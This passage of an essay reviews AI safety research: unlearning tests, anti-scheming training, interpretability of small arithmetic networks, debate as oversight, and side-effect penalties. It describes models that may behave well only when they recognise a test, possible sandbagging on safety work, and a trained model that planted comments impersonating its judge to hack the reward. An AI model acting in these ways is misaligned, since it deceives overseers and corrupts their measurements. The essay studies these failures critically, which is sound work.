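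By 2026, researchers commonly distinguished hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) separates models that only stop producing certain answers from those whose internal representations have also weakened, and places most methods based on standard training updates in the first group. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examines the model's internals as well as its answers, and compares the deleted subject with closely related subjects and with general knowledge. In tests of 12 methods on four models, this distinguished three cases that behavioural tests can confuse: methods that changed almost nothing, methods that mainly damaged related knowledge, and methods that damaged the model as a whole.

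Deeb and Roger deliberately chose facts that can't be worked out from other knowledge, so their definition doesn't cover every kind of forgetting. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) deals with facts that can be worked out. A model might lose the sentence "Harry's father is James Potter" but retain the information that James Potter had a son called Harry. If the goal is to delete the relationship, a test that checks only for the first sentence will overstate how well the deletion worked.

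### Training against covert misbehaviour

The hardest property to measure may be whether a model behaves well when nobody is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend. As a measurable substitute for scheming, the study counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

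Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a written set of principles before it acts, in this case principles that ruled out covert actions and deception. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 scenarios, that differed considerably from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for its o4-mini.

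This is a large improvement in situations the models hadn't trained on, which many of the earlier claims couldn't show. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and that unawareness made them more frequent. They write in the abstract that they can't rule out that it explains part of the reduction. The measured rate of covert actions would be low whether a model had learned to behave well or to recognise tests.

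Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and its overall rate of covert action is 0.4%. If it recognises half of the tests, its rate in the other half is 0.8%, which is still very low. If it recognises 90%, its rate in the rest is 4%. For that rate to be 13%, it would have to recognise about 97% of the tests. Interpreting the 0.4% therefore requires knowing how often the models recognised a test. Counting remarks in the written reasoning gives only a minimum, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Real work may also differ from even the most convincing test.

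The control experiment is to build pairs of scenarios that offer the same opportunity for covert action but differ in how much they look like a test, and run both versions before and after the training. Covert actions should become rarer in both versions if the training works as intended, but mostly in the test-like ones if it mainly teaches the model to behave well when it notices a test. The researchers did part of this check themselves by examining the effect of the model's awareness of being tested. They reported the main weakness in the abstract along with the main result, narrowing their own claim before anyone else had to.

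They also state that the training did not eliminate covert actions. It largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into them, but further attempts to provoke misbehaviour still succeeded. The title describes the work as a stress test and doesn't claim a solution either.

Models that can recognise a test are a problem for other methods too. Cooney and colleagues list this among the remaining difficulties for lie detectors, since a detector that works on a model in an obvious experiment may not work on the same model elsewhere.

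Matched pairs would also help detect a model that secretly put less effort into safety research than into other work. A low score on safety tasks wouldn't show this, because the tasks might just be hard. Researchers could give the model the same coding tasks twice, presented once as safety research and once as ordinary work. Difficulty couldn't explain a consistent difference between the scores. Such a difference in a newer model wouldn't refute the 2025 figures, which concern o3 and o4-mini.

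## Checking an explanation of a small network against rival explanations

A model may behave well in a test only because it recognised the test. Researchers would depend less on such tests if they could work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to do this by looking for circuits, small groups of connected parts that carry out one step of a task, and using them to explain the network's output.

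Many of the most complete explanations are of small networks that do arithmetic. Researchers can run such a network on every possible input and know the right answer to each. Mathematicians also understand these tasks well, which makes it easier to recognise a known method in the weights. But several teams have announced a full explanation, and others have later explained the same kind of network differently. An explanation can fit most of the measurements and still be wrong, so it helps to know whether anyone has compared it with a rival.

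### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add this way with 113 numbers instead of 12. They write in the abstract that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm". Their main network is a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models. An attention mechanism first combines the two inputs, and 512 neurons then process the result. Each neuron computes one number and, if it is negative, replaces it with zero, a rule called ReLU.

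The algorithm they describe has three steps, shown here for 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock:

1. Place each number on a circle. At 30° per hour, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosine and sine of these angles give the points (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).
2. Add the angles using two identities from school trigonometry. The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This is the point at 30°, or one o'clock.
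3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that point. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbour 2 scores 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers, neighbours on the circle are about 3° apart, so their scores would be almost equal. The network therefore uses five circles, and the numbers from 0 to 112 go round them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

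As evidence, Nanda and colleagues show that activations throughout the network rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. A sum of five cosines, one per circle, accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. They also used ablation, deleting parts of the network's computation to see what changed. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything else improved its performance, reducing its loss by 70%.

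This is strong evidence that the network uses circles, but weaker evidence for the second step, which requires multiplying numbers. A ReLU neuron can't do that directly.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and tested whether similar networks also use it. Using 59 numbers, they compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed so that it could only add the two inputs. The second network also learned to answer perfectly, even though its attention could not do the Clock's multiplication.

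Their explanation is an algorithm they call the Pizza, which uses the point halfway between the two inputs. For 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, the midpoint lies at an angle of 15°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line, so each answer has two opposite slices of the pizza. Doubling the angles gives 30° and 390°, which are the same direction. The network can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons.

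The two algorithms can both give perfect answers, but they differ in how confident the network should be. Under the Pizza, it should struggle with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. Under the Clock, the distance between the inputs shouldn't matter. For inputs *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, the scores on one circle are

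- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the right answer depended on this distance, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one. When they kept only one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its output scores and the Clock formula for 75%.

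The Clock formula would account for about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly, because the formulas differ by only one factor. Without the Pizza for comparison, 75% might have seemed like a good but imperfect explanation. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues report is well above 80%, which suggests that their network's outputs follow the Clock pattern, but the outputs don't show how the network produces it.

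This narrowed the conclusion that neural networks in general add using the Clock. It didn't refute the 2023 claim about the original networks, because Zhong and colleagues agreed that a standard transformer uses the Clock. The Clock and the Pizza together still don't account for many networks. By the paper's strict measure, only 34% of its one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of its deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the others for future study.

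### Whether the two algorithms are really different

Two later papers also questioned the Clock explanation for standard transformers. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one Clock network and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at each group's values before the ReLU step. If attention had already added the angles, input pairs with the same answer should have landed on the same point of a circle. In both networks, the pairs instead filled a flat disc, as they do when a network adds the two input points together. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in each case.

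The team found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The output differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain, but they no longer show that the networks use different algorithms.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed an explanation that covers both. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which states when remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that fits all the groups best. McCracken and colleagues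 predict that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and their experiments match this.

This prediction is useful, but the explanation is deliberately more abstract than the earlier ones. McCracken and colleagues describe it as a template that networks can implement in different ways. It covers both the Clock and the Pizza partly because it leaves out details on which they differ. Predicting a particular network's mistakes may still require those details.

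The 2025 results leave much of the original paper intact. Networks of this kind do place numbers on circles, use a few frequencies and produce cosine-shaped scores. How they combine the two inputs is in doubt. Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons' output after ReLU, while the later teams looked at the values going into ReLU, so both sets of measurements can be correct. The word "fully" was too strong, because the original paper did not explain how ReLU turns those input values into the outputs it measured.

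*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still uses the stronger wording, introducing modular addition as a case that researchers have "fully reverse-engineered". Four months earlier, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) had treated exactly how a network uses its circles as an open question, and offered an answer for two-layer networks.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* also describes how a measuring tool can make one algorithm look like two. Networks that multiply instead of adding seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method. The paper attributes this to a form of frequency analysis designed for addition. The version designed for multiplication shows only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. In arithmetic modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which equals 1.

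### Two explanations of how networks combine shuffles

The first rival explanation for modular addition came from studying networks with a different design. In the second case, two teams studied the same design on the same task and reached different explanations.

The network's task is to combine two shuffles of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained the network using representations, which assign a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle.

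According to this explanation, the network looks up the matrices of the two input shuffles and multiplies them. To score a candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then adds up the diagonal entries. In the simplest representation, this sum counts the cards that end up where they started. If the candidate is right, all five cards do, so it gets the highest score.

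The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and ablating them ruined the network's performance. Chughtai and colleagues write in the abstract that their algorithm lets them "completely characterize" the kinds of circuit such networks develop. But their explanation of how ReLU neurons could do the multiplication covers only the one-dimensional case, where each matrix is a single number.

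In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found no matrix multiplication except in that one-dimensional case, which tracks whether a shuffle consists of an odd or even number of swaps. They think the neurons detect which cosets the combined shuffle belongs to. A coset here is a set of shuffles that have something in common, such as all 24 that move the card in position 5 to position 1.

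A neuron can check this particular property by adding two numbers:

| Position | If the first shuffle moves card 5 here | If the second shuffle moves the card here to position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | +4 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +2 | −2 |
| 5 | +4 | −4 |

The numbers sum to zero if the first shuffle moves the card to position 2 and the second moves position 2 to position 1, but not if the positions don't match. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, but other neurons with the signs reversed detect those. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together their answers identify the combined shuffle.

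Both explanations predict very similar output scores. Multiplying matrices gives the number of cards that return to their original position when you apply the true answer and then undo the candidate. Comparing cosets gives the number of cards that the true answer and the candidate put in the same place. These numbers are equal, so a good match between predicted and actual scores couldn't show which explanation was right.

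Stander and colleagues looked for evidence that would distinguish the coset explanation from the matrix explanation. If neurons check cosets, their inputs should be nearly constant within each coset, which the matrix explanation doesn't predict. For more than 99% of the neurons, the inputs varied less within cosets than overall, and for most they varied far less. The team also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that each neuron would detect negative sums as well as positive ones. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹². They call this a very strange property that the matrix explanation does not predict.

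### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Stander and colleagues also wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered their networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* by checking whether the explanation was good enough to prove that a network gives the right answers.

A computer can measure a small network's accuracy without any explanation by trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, but a good explanation should provide a shortcut. Wu and colleagues use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly, and calculate how far the right answer leads the others. They also calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 10 points and the difference could change that lead by at most 6, the real network must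 be right, but if the limit is 12 points, the method can't guarantee the right answer for that pair.

Across 100 trained networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%, even though the networks were almost perfectly accurate. The explanation correctly described individual neurons but did not specify enough about how they work together.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The representation matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, much as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners. The most common representation of five-card shuffles has five such vectors. Each neuron compares two of them, which explains why its input is constant within cosets and why it uses only one representation.

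This explanation also accounts for a previously unexplained result in the earlier work, where networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The first needs five arrows and at least 25 neurons, while the second needs ten arrows and at least 100.

With the new explanation, the method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and took about a third of the time needed to try every pair. For roughly half the networks it guaranteed nothing. Many of these differed from the explanation in ways the team could identify, such as missing some of the comparisons between arrows. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

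A failed guarantee is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the proof may fail either because the explanation is wrong or because the people who translated it into a proof made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues say this about their own test of the coset explanation.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions, including the change to absolute values, on a network that they knew could not work as the coset explanation says. The results went in the same direction as the original results. The interventions had distinguished the coset explanation from matrix multiplication as Chughtai and colleagues described it. But Wu and colleagues needed a network in which the coset explanation was false to find out that the interventions couldn't confirm it, because another mechanism produced the same effects.

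### Which claims survived

| Claim | What later work found |
|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues: the network places numbers on circles and uses a few frequencies | Upheld for networks of this kind |
| Nanda and colleagues: they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm | Too strong, as the way the network combines its inputs is in dispute |
| Zhong and colleagues: similar networks can learn different algorithms | Disputed for the Clock and the Pizza |
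| Chughtai and colleagues: each neuron uses a single representation | Upheld |
| Chughtai and colleagues: the neurons multiply representation matrices | Reinterpreted, as the same measurements fit another mechanism |
| Stander and colleagues: neurons respond to cosets | Upheld |
| Stander and colleagues: they completely reverse-engineered the network | Too strong, as the explanation left out how the neurons work together |

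Readers of the original paper could have seen the problem with the matrix explanation, because its central step was a hypothesis. The Clock explanation had more evidence for each step, and its weakness became clear only after someone had thought of the Pizza explanation. In both cases, the descriptions of individual parts held up better than the claims to have explained the whole network.

A reader can apply the same check to a new explanation by first naming at least one other mechanism that would produce the same behaviour, then finding a measurement on which the two mechanisms would give different results, such as the effect of distance between the inputs. The paper should also report how much of the behaviour its explanation accounts for, and how much the rival accounts for on the same scale. Without the rival's figure, a reader can't tell whether 75% is good. The paper should also report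 how many of the trained networks fit the explanation, since it may be right about one network and wrong about another.

### Sparse autoencoders

Language models are much harder to explain, partly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. They call these items features and hope each one corresponds to a recognisable concept.

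In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model. They split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Human raters found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

Neurons were the right comparison for a claim about how interpretable sparse autoencoder features are. For a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests, the obvious comparison is an ordinary probe trained directly on the model's activations. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this comparison in 2025, probes that used the features did worse than ordinary ones, especially on requests unlike those in the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels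 and colleagues compared the methods on 113 data sets under difficult conditions, such as very few examples or incorrect labels. Probes that used the features sometimes did better on individual data sets but had no consistent advantage.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that these tests involve concepts researchers can already name and label. A probe trained for one known concept has a natural advantage in such tests, while a sparse autoencoder may reveal something nobody thought to look for. This is a reasonable defence of the narrower claim that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery, and the negative results don't contradict the 2023 finding about interpretability. But that claim also needs to be tested against simpler methods, which achieved similar results when Kantamneni and colleagues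 used sparse autoencoders to find poor-quality data and misleading patterns.

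## Repeating the result in harder settings: debate and side-effect penalties

A method can pass every check so far and still work only in the setting where its inventors tried it. The direct way to find out is to repeat the result in a harder setting. Researchers have done this for two methods that began in very small settings: debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and side-effect penalties, which discourage an agent from changing its surroundings more than it needs to.

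### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate questions whose answers people can't check for themselves. Each system states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human then judges which of them said the most useful true things. Training rewards each system only for winning. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win.

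Irving and colleagues support the idea with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI system supplies evidence for the judge to check, the judge can handle the class NP. In a debate, Alice wins if she has an opening statement and can answer every possible reply from Bob, turn after turn, until the judge agrees with her. When the number of turns can grow with the question's length, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

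Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to break her total down, so she says 15 are in the first half and 11 in the second. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now claims 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob challenges the last range. A few rounds later, she has to claim that a single number such as 91 is prime, and the judge can check that 91 = 7 × 13. The judge has only done some addition and tested one number. For primes up to a million, this would take about 20 rounds.

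Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. The theorem also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to challenge.

### Six pixels

The paper's one experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only six bright pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest program argued for the right digit and the other argued for a wrong one. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels instead of six, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest program won 85.2% of the debates.

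The liar had to name its digit before the first move. When Irving and colleagues dropped this rule, the honest program's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Neither program could lie about a pixel. They also didn't have to learn the game, because they chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. The programs therefore came close to the perfect play that the theorem assumes.

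The paper's wording matches this evidence. In their conclusion, Irving and colleagues describe debate in ordinary language as only a proposal, and say that finding out whether it works with human judges will take significant research. When OpenAI, where they worked, announced the 88.9% figure, it included the condition that both programs must declare their digits in advance. Later experiments could change how promising debate looked, but they couldn't make these claims false.

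### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests in which people debated questions, many of them physics problems, before human judges. Dishonest debaters used evasion and ambiguity, so the team wrote new rules to stop them. The team found no rule that would stop what it called obfuscated arguments, long arguments containing a fatal error that nobody can locate.

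One of their examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding the factors, which is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. But they also constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those were much harder to tell from honest ones.

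Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. The honest debater can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope for debate had been "overly optimistic". If debaters have limited computing power, judges can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. This narrowed the theoretical case for debate, because the 2018 paper had assumed unlimited computing power. That assumption had looked like a harmless simplification.

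In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each, so it can express the belief that one step in a thousand is wrong without knowing which. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. The proof that honesty wins requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A long chain of reasoning that fails if any step fails doesn't meet this condition. The protocol therefore helps with some long arguments, but nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

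### Questions about a story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debate on reading comprehension. They asked 194 crowdworkers to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which the workers could view for only 90 seconds. Some workers also saw quotations from the story, and some saw the quotations together with a written argument for each answer. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

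The team suspected that debaters need a chance to reply to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments. It gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% of the time without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Debate had helped a network looking at pixels, but it had not helped people reading prose. Parrish and colleagues had written in the first paper that their result was not strong evidence against debate in general, a limit that appears in neither title.

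*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar questions under considerably different conditions. Judges could read only short, verified quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal. The debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team, and judges could question them for as many rounds as they liked, though more rounds slightly lowered the judges' scores. The study also used a different comparison, consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time).

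When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 made poor use of the story and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so as a consultant it misled judges less often than skilled human liars had.

Better AI debaters brought the advantage back within months. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo and had it write 16 versions of each argument, from which another model picked the most persuasive. The judges again couldn't see the story:

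| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This directly supports the hypothesis that lying is harder, at least for these stories.

But part of the gain over "no help" must come from seeing any of the story, since Parrish and colleagues had found that quotations help even without arguments. Consultants could quote the story too, so debate's advantage over consultancy (10 points for people and 22 for models) is better evidence for debate itself. The experiment also relied on a tool that checked every quotation against the text. Khan and colleagues expect that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. As with the pixels in the MNIST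 game, a debater could choose verified quotations misleadingly but couldn't fake them.

### When the judge sees everything

An AI system that is more capable than its supervisors may reason better than they do about information that everyone has, in addition to having read documents that they haven't. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore compared three tasks that hid an article from the judge with six that hid nothing. The six included mathematics, logic and science questions. The judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

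Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when an article was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks it had a small advantage or none, so the benefit of debate over no help mostly did not carry over. The comparison with consultancy alone would have suggested the opposite, but they point out that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

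Two years later, results for debate without hidden information looked better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The baseline was a fairer form of consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution. The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. Under the main prompt, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

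Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. With only five pairings, they treat this as a hypothesis. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the judge benefited from a stronger model's second opinion, and not measurably from the back-and-forth that the complexity argument depends on.

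### Training with debate

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train AI systems, but in most of these experiments judges only assessed arguments from models that had never been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

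Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. When the same model also trained as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

Kenton and colleagues report in their abstract that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, or 2.1 of 4.7 percentage points. As with the "four-fold" improvement in CoinRun, the gain sounds larger as a ratio than as a difference in scores. They are right to consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because without correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

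The stability also depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to a fooled judge unless designers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge believed them. The solver could not easily refute a lie, and giving it a second turn to reply helped only partly. The researchers could see this happening in mathematics, where the answers were known, but on a question without a known answer they might have seen only that the critic was winning.

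### Back to human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on the topic of little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and had no hidden text to quote. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, moving from 51.3% to 48.8%.

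The claim that debate helps people more than consultancy does has therefore held up, first with human debaters, then with AI debaters and a hidden story, and now with nothing hidden. It is a much smaller claim than the hope that debate would let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves. An accuracy of 57.6% would be a poor basis for training AI systems, since a judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time.

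Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also state that the benefit for people transfers to related questions, on which accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The p-value for this increase is 1.0, so the data don't support the statement. For consultancy, they report the same p-value and correctly conclude that accuracy did not improve.

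All these experiments score whether the judge ends up with the right answer, so their scores wouldn't detect a debater who wins with a true claim but still steers how the judge interprets the evidence or makes later decisions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises this possibility.

### Putting a price on side effects

Side-effect penalties have a shorter experimental record. Researchers wanted a general penalty, with no rule specific to boxes, that would still keep the gridworld agent from trapping its box in a corner.

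*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) starts from how easily an agent can get from one situation, *x*, to another, *y*:

R(*x*; *y*) = the highest average value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve,

where *N* is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor. If the agent can never get to *y*, R is zero. When γ is 1, R is the best possible chance of ever getting there. The penalty compares the agent's current situation *s* with a baseline *b*, the situation that would have resulted if it had done nothing:

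penalty = the average, over all situations *y*, of max{R(*b*; *y*) − R(*s*; *y*), 0}

The penalty covers every situation the agent has made harder to reach. In the stepwise version, "doing nothing" means not acting at the latest step only, so the agent is penalized only once for each change.

In a simplified box game with 20 possible arrangements of agent and box, and with γ = 1, the agent can reach all 20 at the start. If it pushes the box into the corner, it can reach only the five with the box in that corner, so the penalty is 15/20 = 0.75. If it pushes the box to the side, it can undo the move, so the penalty is zero. Suppose the short route through the corner earns 45 points and the longer route earns 43. If the designers multiply the penalty by a weight β, the short route is worth 45 − 0.75β, and the agent prefers the longer one when β is above about 2.7, even though nobody told it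 that corners are bad.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed soon afterwards, replaces situations with goals. The designers give the agent some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that the agent could earn for auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. In its basic form, the penalty is

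penalty = the average, over all auxiliary goals *i*, of |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

Suppose there are three such goals, and pushing the box into the corner lowers the value the agent could attain for the first from 0.8 to 0, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third from 0.7 to 0.9. The penalty is (0.8 + 0 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.33. Unlike relative reachability, which counts only losses, this penalty also counts gains. It therefore discourages an agent from acquiring more power than it needs, which is why people concerned about very capable systems took an interest in it.

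### From grids to SafeLife

In a small grid, a program can work out both penalties exactly. A ten-by-ten grid with an agent and one box has at most 9,900 arrangements. With five identical boxes, it has about seven billion, too many for a program to go through. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) suggests learning a measure of reversibility instead, using a function whose value rises when the agent does something hard to reverse and stays level, on average, when the agent does something it can undo. The penalty is based on the rise.

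In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a much larger game. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Patterns can grow and move even if the agent does nothing, so the agent has to distinguish its own effects from changes that would have happened anyway. The team trained a network to estimate the Q-values and used only one randomly generated auxiliary goal. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused, with a modest loss of performance.

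The claim held up in a harder test. The penalty had worked when a program could calculate it exactly, and it still worked when a network had to estimate it in large, randomly generated levels. Some side effects remained, so the team's word "many" is accurate.

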